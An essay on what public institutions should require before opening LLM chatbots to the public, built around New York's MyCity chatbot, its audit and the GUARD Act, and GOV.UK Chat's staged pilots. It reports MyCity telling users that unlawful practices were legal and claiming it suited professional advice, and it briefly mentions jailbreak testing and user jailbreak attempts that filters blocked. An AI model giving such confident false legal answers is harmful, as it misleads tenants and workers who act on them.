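# What public institutions should require before deploying language models in public-facing services

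## What these services are and what a prerequisite requires

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and generates new text in reply to written requests. Governments, courts and libraries now put these models on their websites and in their apps, where people type questions and read the answers with no member of staff in between. Portugal opened one on its gov.pt portal in January 2025. It covers more than 2,300 public services, and a large technology company runs it, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026). *Evaluating chatbot architectures for public service delivery* (Papadopoulos, Alexopoulos and Charalabidis, 2025) distinguishes chatbots that only inform from chatbots that complete a transaction, such as booking an appointment or filing a form. A chatbot that only informs can still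 cause harm even though it decides nothing, because people act on what they read.

Such a public-facing service involves up to three parties. The deploying institution is the public body that offers the service, and a contractor may build it. The provider is the company that trains, serves, changes and eventually retires the model. Many institutions use a provider-served model, which they reach only through the provider's interface. Others run a model on their own machines and decide when to change it.

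A prerequisite is a condition that the institution must meet before the service may open, with a named person or body able to refuse.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a tenant in New York City asks, "Can my landlord refuse my housing voucher?" Section 8, the main federal voucher programme, typically limits a tenant's share of the rent to 30% of income and covers the rest. In December 2026 the right answer is no. The city has banned such refusals since 2008, and there is a separate state ban. A lower appeals court found the state ban unconstitutional in March 2026 (Phillips Nizer, *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source-of-Income Requirement*, 2026), but New York's highest court upheld it on 23 November (Brand, *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*, 2026). If an official rewrote a web page in the spring to reflect the March ruling,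 that page is now wrong, and readers have no way to tell.

Britain's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using content from the government's website, is a good example of how such a service handles a question, because its makers have described its parts in detail. DSIT, the British science and technology department, published a technical record in October 2025, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains the design.

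The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the institution or its contractor writes in advance. The software attaches it to every question, and the tenant never sees it. In GOV.UK Chat, it includes an instruction to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. Models don't always follow such instructions. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Across 287 questions, adding a list of preferred websites to the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. The institution controls the wording of the prompt, but how closely the model follows it depends largely on the provider's training.

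**Retrieval.** In retrieval grounding, the software splits the official pages into passages beforehand and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model. GOV.UK Chat draws on about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. The institution has more control over this step than any other because it chooses the pages and keeps them current. The voucher question is also most likely to go wrong at this step, because the outdated state page may rank above the city's page or the city's page may be missing from the index.

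*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. The researchers asked ten general-purpose models with web search 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government information in the United States, Canada and Australia. The best model scored 78%, against 93% for five people with a search engine and unlimited time. The researchers then repeated each question a model had got wrong, this time supplying the correct page. In 72% of failures, the model had not found that page, either because it did not search (34.5%) or because its search missed the page (37.6%). Average accuracy also fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, which matters for a tenant whose protection lies partly in city law. These were early-2026 models on the open web, and newer ones probably do better. An agency can force a search for every question, but the model may still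 miss the correct page.

Confining the service to vetted pages leaves more questions unanswered. In the Icelandic test, answers from an archive written between 2011 and 2013 addressed the question 48.5% of the time, against 91.5% for open web search. But reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined, against 6% of the archive answers, where they could object only that a source was out of date. The reviewers, described in the paper as experts, were five social science students with a background in European affairs. When the archive had nothing on a point, the model usually declined to answer, which is better for a tenant than a confident "yes".

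**Generation.** The model now writes an answer from the question, the instructions and the passages. This step belongs to the provider. About a quarter of the failures Liu and colleagues traced occurred after the model had fetched the correct page. With the voucher question, the model might present the March ruling on state law as if it had also struck down the city's law. Models also don't readily admit ignorance. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on questions about British government services and found that they seldom declined to answer and tended to write at length.

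**Filters** check both the user's question and the model's answer. GOV.UK Chat rejects any question that contains an email address, a phone number or a card number, so a tenant who pastes in a landlord's message that includes an email address gets no answer. After generation, a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The institution sets these rules, though the provider again controls the model that applies them. A filter built to catch rudeness or leaked personal data will let through a false statement of housing law if it is politely worded.

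**Display.** The institution designs the screen. GOV.UK Chat links to the pages behind each answer, and *About GOV.UK Chat* includes a warning to double-check. The links and the warning help when the model has misread an accurate page. If the page itself is out of date, the tenant who follows the link will find the same error there.

GOV.UK Chat's **log** keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months. The institution decides what goes into the log and who reads it, though the log is often stored on a hosting company's machines. Unless it includes the retrieved passages and the model version, nobody can later establish whether the page or the model caused a wrong answer. Even a complete log will not show that the tenant gave up on the flat. Majithia and colleagues call the consequences of wrong answers "likely invisible" for this kind of question.

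### Who has to answer for the answer

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the usage of officials, who often apply the word to anything that sounds like good government, and an outsider can check whether it is met. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, an ombudsman or a professional body. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish but can expose a failure that parliament then acts on.

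If the tenant receives a wrong "yes" and loses the flat, the actor is the city agency that opened the service. The forum might be a committee of the city council, which can summon the agency's head, ask who reviewed the housing pages after the March ruling, find the answer inadequate and cut the budget. Publishing the system prompt and the test results would help the committee, but on Bovens's account transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what the agency publishes.

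The agency's head may reply that the contractor built the index, the provider trained the model and another department wrote the page. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and one of his remedies is to hold the whole organisation to account without first working out who did what. That remedy fits public-facing services well, but Facchini (2026) points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* that accountability assumes that whoever explains a system also controls it, and an institution does not control a provider-served model. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) goes further and argues that a municipality cannot reasonably be held accountable for a chatbot's answer that comes without valid legal reasoning. The premise is fair, but the conclusion seems too lenient, because the decision to put such a system in front of the public is itself conduct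 that the municipality can explain and justify.

Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, but he also counts a veto among the possible consequences. Prerequisites can therefore be a form of accountability. An institution is already giving an account, before any tenant has lost a flat, when it must justify its plans to a body that can block the launch.

### Two meanings of fairness

Group fairness requires that outputs or outcomes do not differ systematically between demographic groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the ways relevant to the task be treated similarly. A service can meet either standard without meeting the other.

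Suppose 200 tenants with the same kind of voucher, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, all ask whether a landlord may refuse it. The service gives 80 correct answers in each group, so the rates are equal and group fairness holds. But individual fairness fails, because the 40 people with wrong answers differ from the other 160 only in their spelling mistakes, which have no bearing on their rights.

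In a second version of the example, spelling no longer matters. The service always answers the refusal question correctly and always gets a question about housing inspections wrong. Everyone who asks the same thing gets the same treatment, so individual fairness holds. In group A, 90 people ask about refusals and 10 about inspections; in group B, the split is 60 and 40. Group A gets 90% correct answers and group B gets 60%, so group fairness fails.

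Facchini describes a common design for measuring such differences, which compares two people who are identical except for one demographic attribute and so should be treated identically. Each pair tests individual fairness for that attribute, and the average over many pairs shows whether one group fares worse. An audit that varied only names would still miss the spelling problem. Both calculations also leave out people who never reach the service. Papadopoulos and colleagues list people with disabilities and people without internet access or digital skills among the fairness concerns.

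### Four instruments

Institutions have four ways of finding out whether a service is fit for public use, and the four are easy to confuse. The entries for the voucher service are illustrations.

| Instrument | When | What it yields | For the voucher service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before launch, on paper | A forecast of whom the system could harm and how the institution will limit the harm | A wrong "yes" could cost a tenant a flat, so the screen also offers the housing office's number |
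| Accuracy test | Before launch and after changes | The share of correct answers on questions with known answers | Housing lawyers mark 200 answers about vouchers |
| Fairness audit | Before launch and again later | Differences in treatment by sex, ethnicity or similar characteristics | Testers send the same question under different names |
| Monitoring | While the service runs | Repeated measurements, with thresholds for correction, a new audit or shutdown | Staff check a weekly sample and suspend the topic after two wrong answers on refusals |

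DSIT keeps some of these apart in its record of GOV.UK Chat, which lists the data protection impact assessment and the accuracy tests under separate headings. The Government Digital Service also separates tests against prepared answers from the monitoring of live conversations. If the voucher service had passed an accuracy test in October 2026 against an answer key that followed the March ruling, its answers on state law would have become wrong on 23 November without any change to the software, and only monitoring could have caught the errors. Earlier measurements can also become out of date when a provider alters its model. An accuracy score of 95% doesn't show who receives the wrong 5%, so the fairness audit has to examine that.

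### From principle to prerequisite

"Answers should be accurate" is a principle almost everyone agrees with, but it does not by itself stop an inaccurate service from opening. To make it a prerequisite, an institution has to add a threshold, the evidence that will show whether the service meets it, a person or body who decides, and the power to refuse. For the voucher service, the prerequisite might be that at least 95% of answers to 200 questions written by housing lawyers are correct, and that none describes an unlawful refusal as lawful. The housing commissioner would review the results, and the service would stay closed without the commissioner's signature. These numbers are invented, but a stated threshold gives people something specific to dispute.

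The Western Australian Government's *Government Public Facing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots (Large Language Models)* lists dos and don'ts for agencies. They should make clear that users are dealing with a chatbot, check the underlying data for errors and bias, monitor regularly and let people reach a human. They should not replace human contact completely or bring in outside chatbots without adequate security and risk assessments. The advice is sensible but sets no level of accuracy and gives nobody the power to stop a launch. In its worked example, an official named Luis wants a chatbot to answer questions about a disease outbreak. The idea is rated high risk, and Luis is advised to assess the risks, consult widely and, if he proceeds, be "extremely mindful" of the law and ethics.

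Agencies must also complete a self-assessment under a framework from the WA Government (2025), which an accountable officer, an executive within the agency, must approve. This approval is the closest thing to a prerequisite for launch, but it comes from the agency that wants the service. Projects with medium or high remaining risk, certain central funding or a cost above $5 million also go to an advisory board of outside and government experts. The board's advice is non-binding, and the WA Government tells agencies that they can continue while the board deliberates, so these criteria add a review but do not determine whether the service launches.

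### Why have a gate, and how heavy

The main argument for prerequisites is that people depend on public services in a way they do not depend on a shop, where anyone who distrusts the chatbot can go elsewhere. As Einarsson and colleagues note, citizens often have little choice but to turn to a public service, and they rely on the institution to stand behind what it tells them. Errors can also reach more people. A clerk who misunderstands the voucher rules misleads the people at one counter, and a colleague may give the next caller the right answer, but one outdated page in an index can mislead everyone who asks. About 123,000 households in New York City use Section 8, by the city figures that Brand cites. If one in a hundred put the question to the service in a year, 1,230 households would get the same wrong answer. Correcting the page fixes the answer for everyone who asks afterwards, but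 does not help those who have already acted on the wrong one.

The main argument against heavy prerequisites is that waiting has drawbacks too. Until the service opens, the tenant has to queue for telephone staff who also make mistakes, use a search engine, or ask a general-purpose assistant that no public body has tested. User research for GOV.UK Chat found it faster and easier than browsing the website alone, but only comparable to the site's own search, so opening early has a real but perhaps modest benefit. It would be fairer to compare the service with whatever the public uses now than to demand zero errors, which would be hard to defend when careful people with unlimited time got 7% of Liu and colleagues' questions wrong.

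This objection is strongest against slow procedures, and some checks are quick. New South Wales has cut its initial assessment from days to under half an hour, according to GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* (2026), though a chatbot that helps people apply for government services still counts as high risk and goes to a review committee. In Iceland, the pre-launch review took about eight weeks and produced 551 evaluations at roughly €10 each, or under €6,000 in reviewers' fees. The time mattered more than the money because Iceland was to vote on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks with the European Union, and a review that ran into September would have delayed the service until voters no longer needed it.

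## New York City's MyCity chatbot and the assessment office created after it

In 2024, journalists found that New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told users that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online for almost two more years. The City Council has since created an office to assess such systems before agencies deploy them. By the end of August 2026, the city had budgeted six posts for that office and announced little else.

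### Launch and first tests

Mayor Eric Adams announced the MyCity online portal in January 2022 as a "one-stop shop" for city services. The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) added a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about permits, licences and regulations, and Adams presented it at an event that October. A city press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior*. The chatbot used a provider-served OpenAI model, which the city accessed through Microsoft's cloud service.

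The Markup, a technology newsroom, and THE CITY, a non-profit newsroom in New York, tested the chatbot and published their results on 29 March 2024. The reporters asked questions a small business owner might have about employment, housing and consumer law. The chatbot answered that employers could take a share of their staff's tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. A 2020 city law requires businesses to take cash. The chatbot also gave a wrong answer to a question about the minimum wage.

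The reporters chose the questions, so their results can't be used to estimate the chatbot's overall error rate. But the questions were ordinary and had settled answers, and an employer who followed the chatbot's answer to the first would have taken money from staff illegally.

The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. A tenant lawyer asked it whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord doesn't make repairs, and posted a screenshot of its answer, a firm "no". The reporters sent the same wording twice, and both responses were very different from the one the lawyer got.

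The city left the chatbot running and rewrote the notice on its page. The old notice had already warned of "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new one called the chatbot "a beta product", meaning it was still being tested, and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice and to check them against the links. Officials also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

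Adams said that his staff were finding the problems and would fix them, and that the city would end up with "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that made bad mistakes before it improved. Nobody can write a test that anticipates everything the public will ask, and live questions are a good source of new test items. But the city did not need the public to discover the errors about tips and the minimum wage, because an employment lawyer would think of those topics within minutes. The comparison with MapQuest is also weak, because a driver on the wrong road soon notices, while an employer who has wrongly kept tips may find out only when a worker complains.

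### The City Comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System*, published on 30 December 2025, covers the whole portal. The Comptroller, the city's elected chief auditor, examined whether MyCity made services easier to get and let the city track its agencies' performance in real time, and concluded that it did neither in any meaningful way. The Office of Technology and Innovation had spent more than $100 million through over 120 agreements, had used about 50 vendors, and wanted about $81 million more.

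Much of the audit concerns project management and contract oversight. One contractor, Innovative Business Concepts, received $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, project plans with deadlines, and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these repeatedly over many months, and OTI produced no evidence that the firm had delivered them. OTI replied that it had worked in an agile way, settling requirements as it went, and had never expected a final plan. The auditors answered that the contracts listed the plans as deliverables. OTI also said it had compared the cost of building the system with that of buying one, but supplied no record of the comparison. It disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations.

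The auditors examined the chatbot itself, though this was a small part of their work. By then OTI had widened the chatbot's scope, adding material from 311, the city's general information service, in March 2025, a year after the journalists' report. When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to city government topics. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, but "5 year old kid" worked. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

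OTI's staff had found similar gaps. They reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The earlier narrowing of its scope may have contributed, although the audit does not identify the cause. The auditors' published examples don't repeat the 2024 questions on tips, cash or vouchers, so they don't show whether the city had fixed those answers.

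OTI disputed this, saying that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate week after week, with almost no invented content. The auditors found that OTI had divided by the number of prompts "recorded" rather than the number of questions asked. When all questions were counted, the rates for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. OTI had also left out answers that its staff had marked as having "room for improvement". Under the 95% pass mark in the previous section's voucher example, the chatbot would have passed or failed depending on which questions were counted, so a threshold is of little use unless someone specifies the calculation beforehand.

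The two sides also calculated user satisfaction differently. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions, or about 35 a day, and 70 respondents pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 50 of them thumbs-down. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while OTI put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, roughly 50 divided by 2,200. OTI's method counts everyone who pressed nothing as content. The auditors' figure could be too high, because annoyed people may be more likely to press a button. Neither figure measures accuracy, since an employer wrongly told that he can keep workers' tips might well press thumbs-up.

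The auditors recommended red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) answered that it already did this. It supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence from before or around the launch, but the summary was too brief for the auditors to tell whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. Even a thorough test from 2023 would have been weak evidence about the service in 2025. OTI's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's annual register, lists the chatbot's model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, about eight months after the chatbot opened, so the 2023 test cannot have covered it.

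### Closure on grounds of cost

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams in January 2026 and soon announced that the city had a $12 billion budget gap. When reporters asked what he might cut, he named the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* adds that building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 and that its running cost was unclear. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and put up a notice that the "beta test has ended".

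Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the gap. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving could not close it, and offered it as an example of careless spending. The service closed about 22 months after the first published evidence that it was giving unlawful advice. It closed because a new mayor wanted savings and a colleague had read news coverage of the chatbot. If the city had set a monitoring threshold, such as suspending any topic after a confirmed error about the law, it could have withdrawn the answers on tips in the week the journalists published.

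### Which prerequisite would have caught what

| Failure | What would have caught it | What the city had |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on tips, cash, vouchers and the minimum wage | An accuracy test with questions from employment and housing lawyers, and no tolerance for answers that approve unlawful conduct | A one-page summary of a test in 2023 |
| Different answers to the same question | The same test, with each question sent many times | Weekly reports; the one for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers |
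| No answer to questions within the service's remit | An accuracy test that counts a refusal as a failure if an official page has the answer | Staff review of unanswered questions after launch |
| Worse results for unusual grammar or lower-case letters | A fairness audit with pairs of differently worded questions | No such audit among the evidence that the auditors describe |
| Missing plans and cost estimates | Payment only on delivery | Contracts that required the plans |

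Most of these tests take little work. Thirty questions from a lawyer would probably have been enough to expose the errors on tips and cash. Inconsistency is harder to find because testers have to ask the same question repeatedly. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly four times out of five. Asking ten times instead of once raises the chance of seeing at least one wrong answer from 20% to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

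Catching the grammar failures would have required different test questions from those lawyers would write, because lawyers tend to write in complete sentences. The auditors noted that people with learning disabilities or English as a second language may fare worse with such a system. A system that treats two parents differently because of their word order violates individual fairness. If the parents it treats worse mostly belong to certain language groups, it also violates group fairness. The city already required bias audits of the hiring software that private employers use.

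The city did have something close to a prerequisite for speed. A citywide policy requires agencies to test the performance of public-facing applications before deployment, sets maximum response times, and requires a quality assurance director and project managers to approve the results. OTI's own tests found that the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load. For 311 questions, the 90th-percentile response time was between 12.4 and 16.2 seconds, against a limit of five. OTI responded that these were "complex" transactions and that the limit for those was 50 seconds. The auditors did not accept that opening a chat window was complex. So even with written limits and required approvals, OTI could still argue about which limit applied after seeing the results.

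It is doubtful that anyone could have refused the launch on grounds of accuracy. At a panel in March 2024, shortly before the journalists published, Rakesh Malhotra of Nuvalence, a firm that worked on the chatbot, described his meetings with Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services. Malhotra said the question was always "How do we get to yes?" and that the team worked through concerns without letting them slow things down. That attitude is reasonable for a team building a product, but enforcing a prerequisite also requires someone outside the team who can say no. Kim mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said that this "can't happen to government".

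### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer that answers may be wrong has some value. It is accurate, takes little effort to add, and may lead a careful user to open the linked page. GOV.UK Chat has one too. Testing won't eliminate every error, so a service that has passed its tests should still tell people that mistakes remain.

MyCity's disclaimer had to do much more than that, and it could not. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which ones are wrong. An employer who follows it faithfully has to check every answer against the official pages, so the chatbot saves no time. The city had also advertised the service as a source of trusted information, and Kim told the same panel that it had "garnered trust". People who see both the warning and the advertising may reasonably believe the advertising, since that is more convenient.

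The users who saw the disclaimer were also landlords and employers, while the people who stood to lose a flat or a share of the tips were tenants and waiters who may never have opened the chatbot. By early 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before they could use it, but a business owner who accepts a risk for himself can't accept it on behalf of his staff.

OTI might have learned from a test that the chatbot's answer on tips was wrong, and could then have corrected the answer or blocked the topic. Writing a disclaimer gave it no such information. The beta label had a similar weakness. A beta test normally ends with a decision about whether the product is ready, but two years after launch, OTI told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

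### The GUARD Act

On 25 November 2025, while Adams was still mayor, the City Council passed a package of bills called the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. It was at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of AI, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The Council complained in *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) that the earlier plan and guidance from OTI, which also ran the chatbot, were voluntary and had no means of enforcement. OTI's own wording supports the complaint. Its *Artificial Intelligence: Principles & Definitions* (2024), which took effect 24 days before the journalists published their tests, lists validity and reliability first among its principles and "encourages agencies to consider" them.

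The three central bills became Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025, according to *Local Laws of 2025*, a list on intro.nyc, which tracks New York City Council legislation. The Council amended all three before passing them. Three sources show the main changes when compared with the Council's summary of the final bills: the original text of *Int. No. 199*, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024), and OTI's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 926* (2024).

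| Law | Earlier version | Version the Council passed |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 188 (Introduction 199) | An office that analyses tools, assesses them before deployment, advises agencies and recommends good practice | An Office of Algorithmic Accountability that also conducts "corrective action" |
| Local Law 193 (Introduction 926) | OTI writes rules for agencies' use of AI | The new office sets basic compliance standards for developing, buying, deploying and using AI that affects the public |
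| Local Law 195 (Introduction 1024) | A public list of AI tools approved for use, with the name of whoever approved each one | A public list of AI systems that the office has assessed before deployment |

Under the first law, the office must assess the risks of a tool's intended use before deployment and report a summary of the results to the Council and the mayor. It must also run a public platform for comments and questions, and set up a complaint procedure. The original bill covered only complaints about unlawful discrimination. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) describes the final version as covering complaints about the city's use of algorithmic tools. This change is important for a service like MyCity because the original procedure might not have covered a false answer about tips, which doesn't discriminate against any particular person or group.

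A public chatbot should fall within the office's remit. The city's existing reporting law applies only to tools that help make or carry out decisions with a material effect on the public. OTI's guidance on that law uses a chatbot as an example of a tool that agencies must report, because it treats giving information to the public as a material effect. An agency could otherwise argue that the law doesn't cover a chatbot because it only provides information.

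The sponsors of Local Law 193 say its standards will cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The Council's formal summary mentions only "basic compliance standards", so the law's effect depends largely on what the office writes. Requiring someone other than the deploying agency to measure accuracy, with a fixed denominator, would make another dispute like the one over OTI's 95% figure much less likely. If the office only required agencies to have a testing procedure, the one-page summary would probably have been enough for OTI to comply.

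The new public list could improve on the city's existing register, but only if the office publishes its findings along with the tools' names. Nineteen agencies reported 86 tools in the register for 2025, up from 55 tools the year before. The register covers 18 kinds of information, including each tool's vendor, data and purpose, but not test results or known errors. The MyCity entry describes the chatbot as "fully autonomous" and gives its type of computation as "ranking", although the chatbot writes text. The entry does not mention that the chatbot has given wrong answers.

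### Whether the office can refuse

The new office can do more than advise, but none of the published summaries of the law mentions a power to stop a launch. They describe a duty to assess tools before deployment and a duty to conduct corrective action "related to the city's use" of a tool. The quoted phrase most naturally refers to a tool that an agency is already using. Corrective action might include ordering an agency to withdraw a chatbot, or it might mean only requesting changes. The amendment to the public list is another reason not to assume that the office can stop a launch, since the earlier version implied that somebody approves each tool, while the final version records only that an assessment took place.

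At a Council hearing in October 2024, a representative of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, wanted the office to have more than an advisory role, including the ability to examine code and act against problematic tools. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who sponsored the bill, agreed, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on the role of the office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024). The New York Civil Liberties Union opposed the bills as written. Its representative warned that without clear requirements, the bills risked entrenching ineffective regulation, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz* (2024).

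OTI argued against binding rules, saying they would soon be out of date and would be harder to revise than guidance. In citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024), it added that a new office might undo work already under way and take over some of the investigative duties of the city's human rights commission. The concern about outdated rules is fair when a rule names a particular technique or model. It is less convincing for a rule that a chatbot must answer questions about the minimum wage correctly, because that rule will make sense whatever model the city uses.

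Local Law 193 may offer another way to create a veto. The office sets standards for deployment, and it could write one that bars agencies from launching a public-facing service until the office has accepted the test results. That would be a true prerequisite if the standard binds agencies and the office can withstand pressure from above. The original bill had the mayor appoint the office's director. A director appointed that way would owe the job to the person whose projects the office may need to delay, and Adams personally promoted MyCity.

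### A late start

The law required the city to create the office by June 2026. That summer, City Hall said the work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions. It had announced nothing further about the office's work or plans by the end of August, according to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), Route Fifty's reprint of a City & State article.

Six people may be enough for written risk assessments. The register grew by 31 tools in 2025, and at that rate each of the six would have about five new tools to assess a year. But they would also have to deal with the 86 tools already on the register, answer complaints and write the standards. They would probably need outside help to run independent accuracy tests on every public chatbot.

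The city had an early warning that it needed such an office. In February 2023, seven months before the chatbot opened, New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the city had no "effective AI governance framework" (quoted in City & State, *State comptroller*, 2023). His audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies, including the police and education departments. Agencies had to report some uses of AI each year, but no rules or guidance governed how they used it.

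In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, DiNapoli credited the city with a definition of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI, a steering committee and the beginnings of a risk-assessment process. But the auditors judged that OTI had only "partially implemented" each of the three recommendations from 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. OTI had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, and the city still had no complete inventory of its tools and no formal process for public concerns. OTI pointed to the record number of tools in its latest register, but that number depends on agencies reporting their own tools. When the auditors' review ended in April 2026, risk assessments were still voluntary or consultative, so an agency could open a chatbot to the public without one.

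## GOV.UK Chat and the Alaska courts' assistant: testing in stages before release

New York City opened the MyCity chatbot to every business owner at once, and journalists found its worst errors about six months later. Britain and Alaska were slower to open theirs. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, took almost three years to go from a first prototype of GOV.UK Chat to a public launch, and ran three pilots with limited groups in between. The Alaska Court System planned a three-month project to build an assistant for probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property, but ended up testing the assistant for more than a year.

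### Three pilots of GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases of about two weeks each (GDS, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). The first three phases were internal and included red-teaming by officials from across government. A dozen users tried the prototype in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth.

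Of the 157 people whose survey answers GDS analysed, nearly 70% found the chatbot's responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But GDS also asked experts to mark a sample of the answers, and they found that accuracy was too low for a government website. The chatbot sometimes gave made-up information, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, which is a reason to expect little from an on-screen warning.

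GDS kept the service closed and reworked it. The prototype had handled each web page as a single block, but some pages were too long for the model, so the team began to split them into sections. The team also added filters, an introduction for new users and a link under each answer to the official page. Specialists at HMRC, the British tax authority, scored the answers as the design changed, and the team compared answers with examples prepared by GOV.UK's writers.

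The second pilot began in November 2024. GDS put a link on selected business pages and admitted people from a waiting list, according to the Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Researchers gave 99 people five timed tasks each, asked 15 others to keep diaries for a week, and scored 1,084 answers by hand. They noticed that some people got no answer because of how they had phrased the question. GDS found this fault during a pilot, whereas the New York auditors found much the same fault in MyCity two years after its launch. GDS changed the chatbot so that it asks a clarifying question when the first one is ambiguous and gives a partial answer when the official guidance covers only part of a question.

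The third pilot, in 2025, moved the chatbot into the GOV.UK app. The plan allowed for up to 2,000 people, but 641 took part and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

| Stage | People | Model | Main finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, 2023 | 1,000 invited | GPT-3.5 | Most users liked it, but accuracy was too low | Keep it closed and rework it |
| Business pages, from November 2024 | 10,136 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Some people got no answer because of their phrasing | Add clarifying questions and test again |
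| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Users wanted faster answers | Open it to all users of the app |
| Unpublicised release in the app, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | Claude | Performance matched the pilot | Announce it on 14 May 2026 |

By March 2026, GDS put accuracy at 90% across all topics, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark. It counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. GDS also reported that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). New York's technology office did not publish both an accuracy rate and an answer rate for MyCity, so its 95% figure was hard to interpret.

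The evidence on whether users found the chatbot more useful over time is much weaker. GDS reported that 73% of app users found it useful and 64% were satisfied, but only 45 people answered that survey. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%, so the survey doesn't show an improvement on 2023. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and in a separate study with 144 participants, satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies. The newest models were more accurate but slower, and GDS put accuracy ahead of speed.

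Before the app pilot, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, tried to jailbreak the chatbot, which means tricking it into producing something its operator has forbidden. The testers who carried out a general security check tried too. According to DSIT, both found the chatbot resilient but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts by users during the second and third pilots and reported that the filters had stopped them all.

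### The decision to open

The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, so that staff could watch how people used it before demand grew. Over the next seven weeks it handled more than 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If all of those questions were within scope and performance matched the pilot, about 1,300 answers fell short of GDS's standard. Most were probably incomplete rather than false, but GDS hasn't published the number of each, which matters when someone uses an answer to work out a tax bill.

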